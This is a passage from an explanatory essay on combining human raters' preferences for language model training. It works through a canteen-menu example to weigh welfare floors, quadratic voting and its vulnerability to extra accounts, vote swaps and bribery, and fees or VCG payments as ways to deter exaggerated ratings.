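Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider harm floors, where the developer maximises total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen level. In effect, people who would otherwise fall below that level get just enough extra weight to reach it. In the canteen, the effect of a floor depends on how the developer defines it.

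| Condition | How often the model writes A | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 100% | +17.5 |
| Nobody ends up more than 1 unit below a random model | 100% | +17.5 |
| Nobody loses more than 5% of the most they could gain | 52.5% | +0.9 |
| Nobody does worse than under a random model | 50% | 0 |
| Nobody does worse than under random dictatorship | 10% | −14.0 |

A floor in units takes intensity into account. Under it, the model can write A every time, because each colleague loses only a quarter of a unit, but it can't write B every time, because each advocate would lose 4 units. A floor set as a percentage of each person's possible gain treats a mild disappointment like a severe one, and here it protects the majority at the advocates' expense. With only two menus, every gain for one group is a loss for the other, so strict floors leave almost no room to improve the total.

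Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from 2,387 people on language model responses. When they maximised total welfare, used pooled RLHF or used random dictatorship, some participants did worse than under a random model. Welfare floors prevented this, but tighter floors reduced average welfare more. A small number of people accounted for most of this loss, and removing one of them made everyone else better off.

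That gives people a reason to exaggerate when there is a floor, even though floors protect those who would suffer badly. Suppose the office adopts the floor of 1 unit and one colleague claims to prefer B by 10 units when she really prefers it by 0.5. To keep her above the floor, the model can write A at most 60% of the time, and the true total falls from 17.5 to 3.5.

### Extra accounts and swapped votes

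Under quadratic voting, the credits a voter needs rise with the square of the votes she casts, but she can avoid much of this increase by using several accounts. An advocate with 64 credits can cast 8 votes from one account. If she puts 32 credits in each of two accounts, she can cast 5.66 votes from each, or 11.3 in total. Splitting a fixed number of credits evenly over n accounts multiplies her votes by the square root of n. If a panel gives every account its own free credits, a second account doubles her credits.

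The majority can do this too. If each of the ninety splits her quarter of a credit across four accounts, she casts one vote instead of half a vote, and B beats A by 90 to 80.

Charging for each account doesn't solve the problem. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. If each account has a fixed fee, the best strategy is to put an amount equal to the fee in each one. With a fee of 1 credit, our advocate can use her 64 credits to open 32 accounts and cast one vote from each. Twice the credits would buy twice the votes, so the price per vote is flat and votes no longer measure how much people care.

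Bennett and colleagues replayed 50 past votes from five such organisations to see what an attack would cost. They estimate that under quadratic voting an attacker could have won a $300 million vote at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, by splitting about $75,000 among many wallets. The same money in one wallet would have bought 1/259 of the votes needed. The attacks were hypothetical, and a company that checks the identity of a few hundred paid raters is much better protected.

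Identity checks don't stop real people from cooperating. Suppose an advocate would spend 64 credits on 8 votes about the menu, and a colleague would spend 64 on 8 votes about parking. If each instead casts 4 votes on both questions, each question still gets 8 votes, but each person spends only 32 credits. If each splits the full 64 credits evenly, each question gets about 11.3 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes this kind of swap, which raises each person's voting power by a factor of √2. The ballots would look the same as those of two people who care about both questions.

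An advocate could also get help from people who have no preference either way. She would have to spend 64 credits to cast eight votes herself, but eight friends could cast one vote each for a total of 8 credits. Georgescu and colleagues think people would join such a scheme only if it left none of them worse off, which rules out friends who want their credits for something else. Paying those friends might persuade them, and *DAO Decentralization* (2023) warns that quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper.

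One possible defence is to discount votes from people who seem to be acting together. *New Online Communities* (2023) describes proposals by Miller, Weyl and Erichsen to do this based on shared group membership. But animal advocates often belong to the same organisations and sincerely agree with one another. If the system treated all ten advocates as one person with 640 credits, they would cast about 25 votes instead of 80, and B would win.

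### What should a strong claim cost?

A burden on making strong claims screens out false ones if it is too great for people who care a little but not for people who care a lot. Suppose a strong claim has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the menu. Making that claim is then worth 0.08 units to an advocate and 0.005 to a colleague, so any burden between those amounts would deter the colleague but not the advocate.

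A fee can prevent exaggeration only if people have similar incomes. If a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income, a colleague who earns 16 times as much as an advocate would pay the same fee to exaggerate as the advocate would to tell the truth. A fee would therefore deter poor advocates from reporting their preferences truthfully before it deterred rich colleagues from exaggerating. The money isn't wasted, though, because the version of quadratic voting that Georgescu and colleagues describe returns it to the other voters.

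A more precise scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. It charges someone only if their report changes the result, and the charge equals everyone else's total loss from the change. One colleague who alone switched the menu to B would pay 35.5 units to gain half a unit. But if five colleagues each claim a 10, B wins by 92.5 to 80, and none of them pays, because B would still have won if any one of them had been honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that several researchers have adapted such payments to RLHF, but consider financial incentives often impractical there.

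A developer could ask people who claim a strong preference to spend twenty minutes explaining it. This would favour students and retired people over parents with two jobs, and people who write easily over people who don't, although time seems fairer than money because everyone has the same number of hours in a day. The time also can't be recovered. And if the developer pays raters by the hour, they lose nothing by writing the explanation and may even earn more by exaggerating.

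Giving up votes on other questions takes no money and little time, but it favours single-issue campaigners. It also stops deterring exaggeration when the outcomes of the other questions aren't in doubt. If each of the ninety is sure to get her way on parking and everything else, she loses nothing by spending all 100 of her credits on lunch. If everyone does that, each person casts 10 votes, and B wins by 900 to 100, just as it did when everyone claimed the maximum on a free rating scale.
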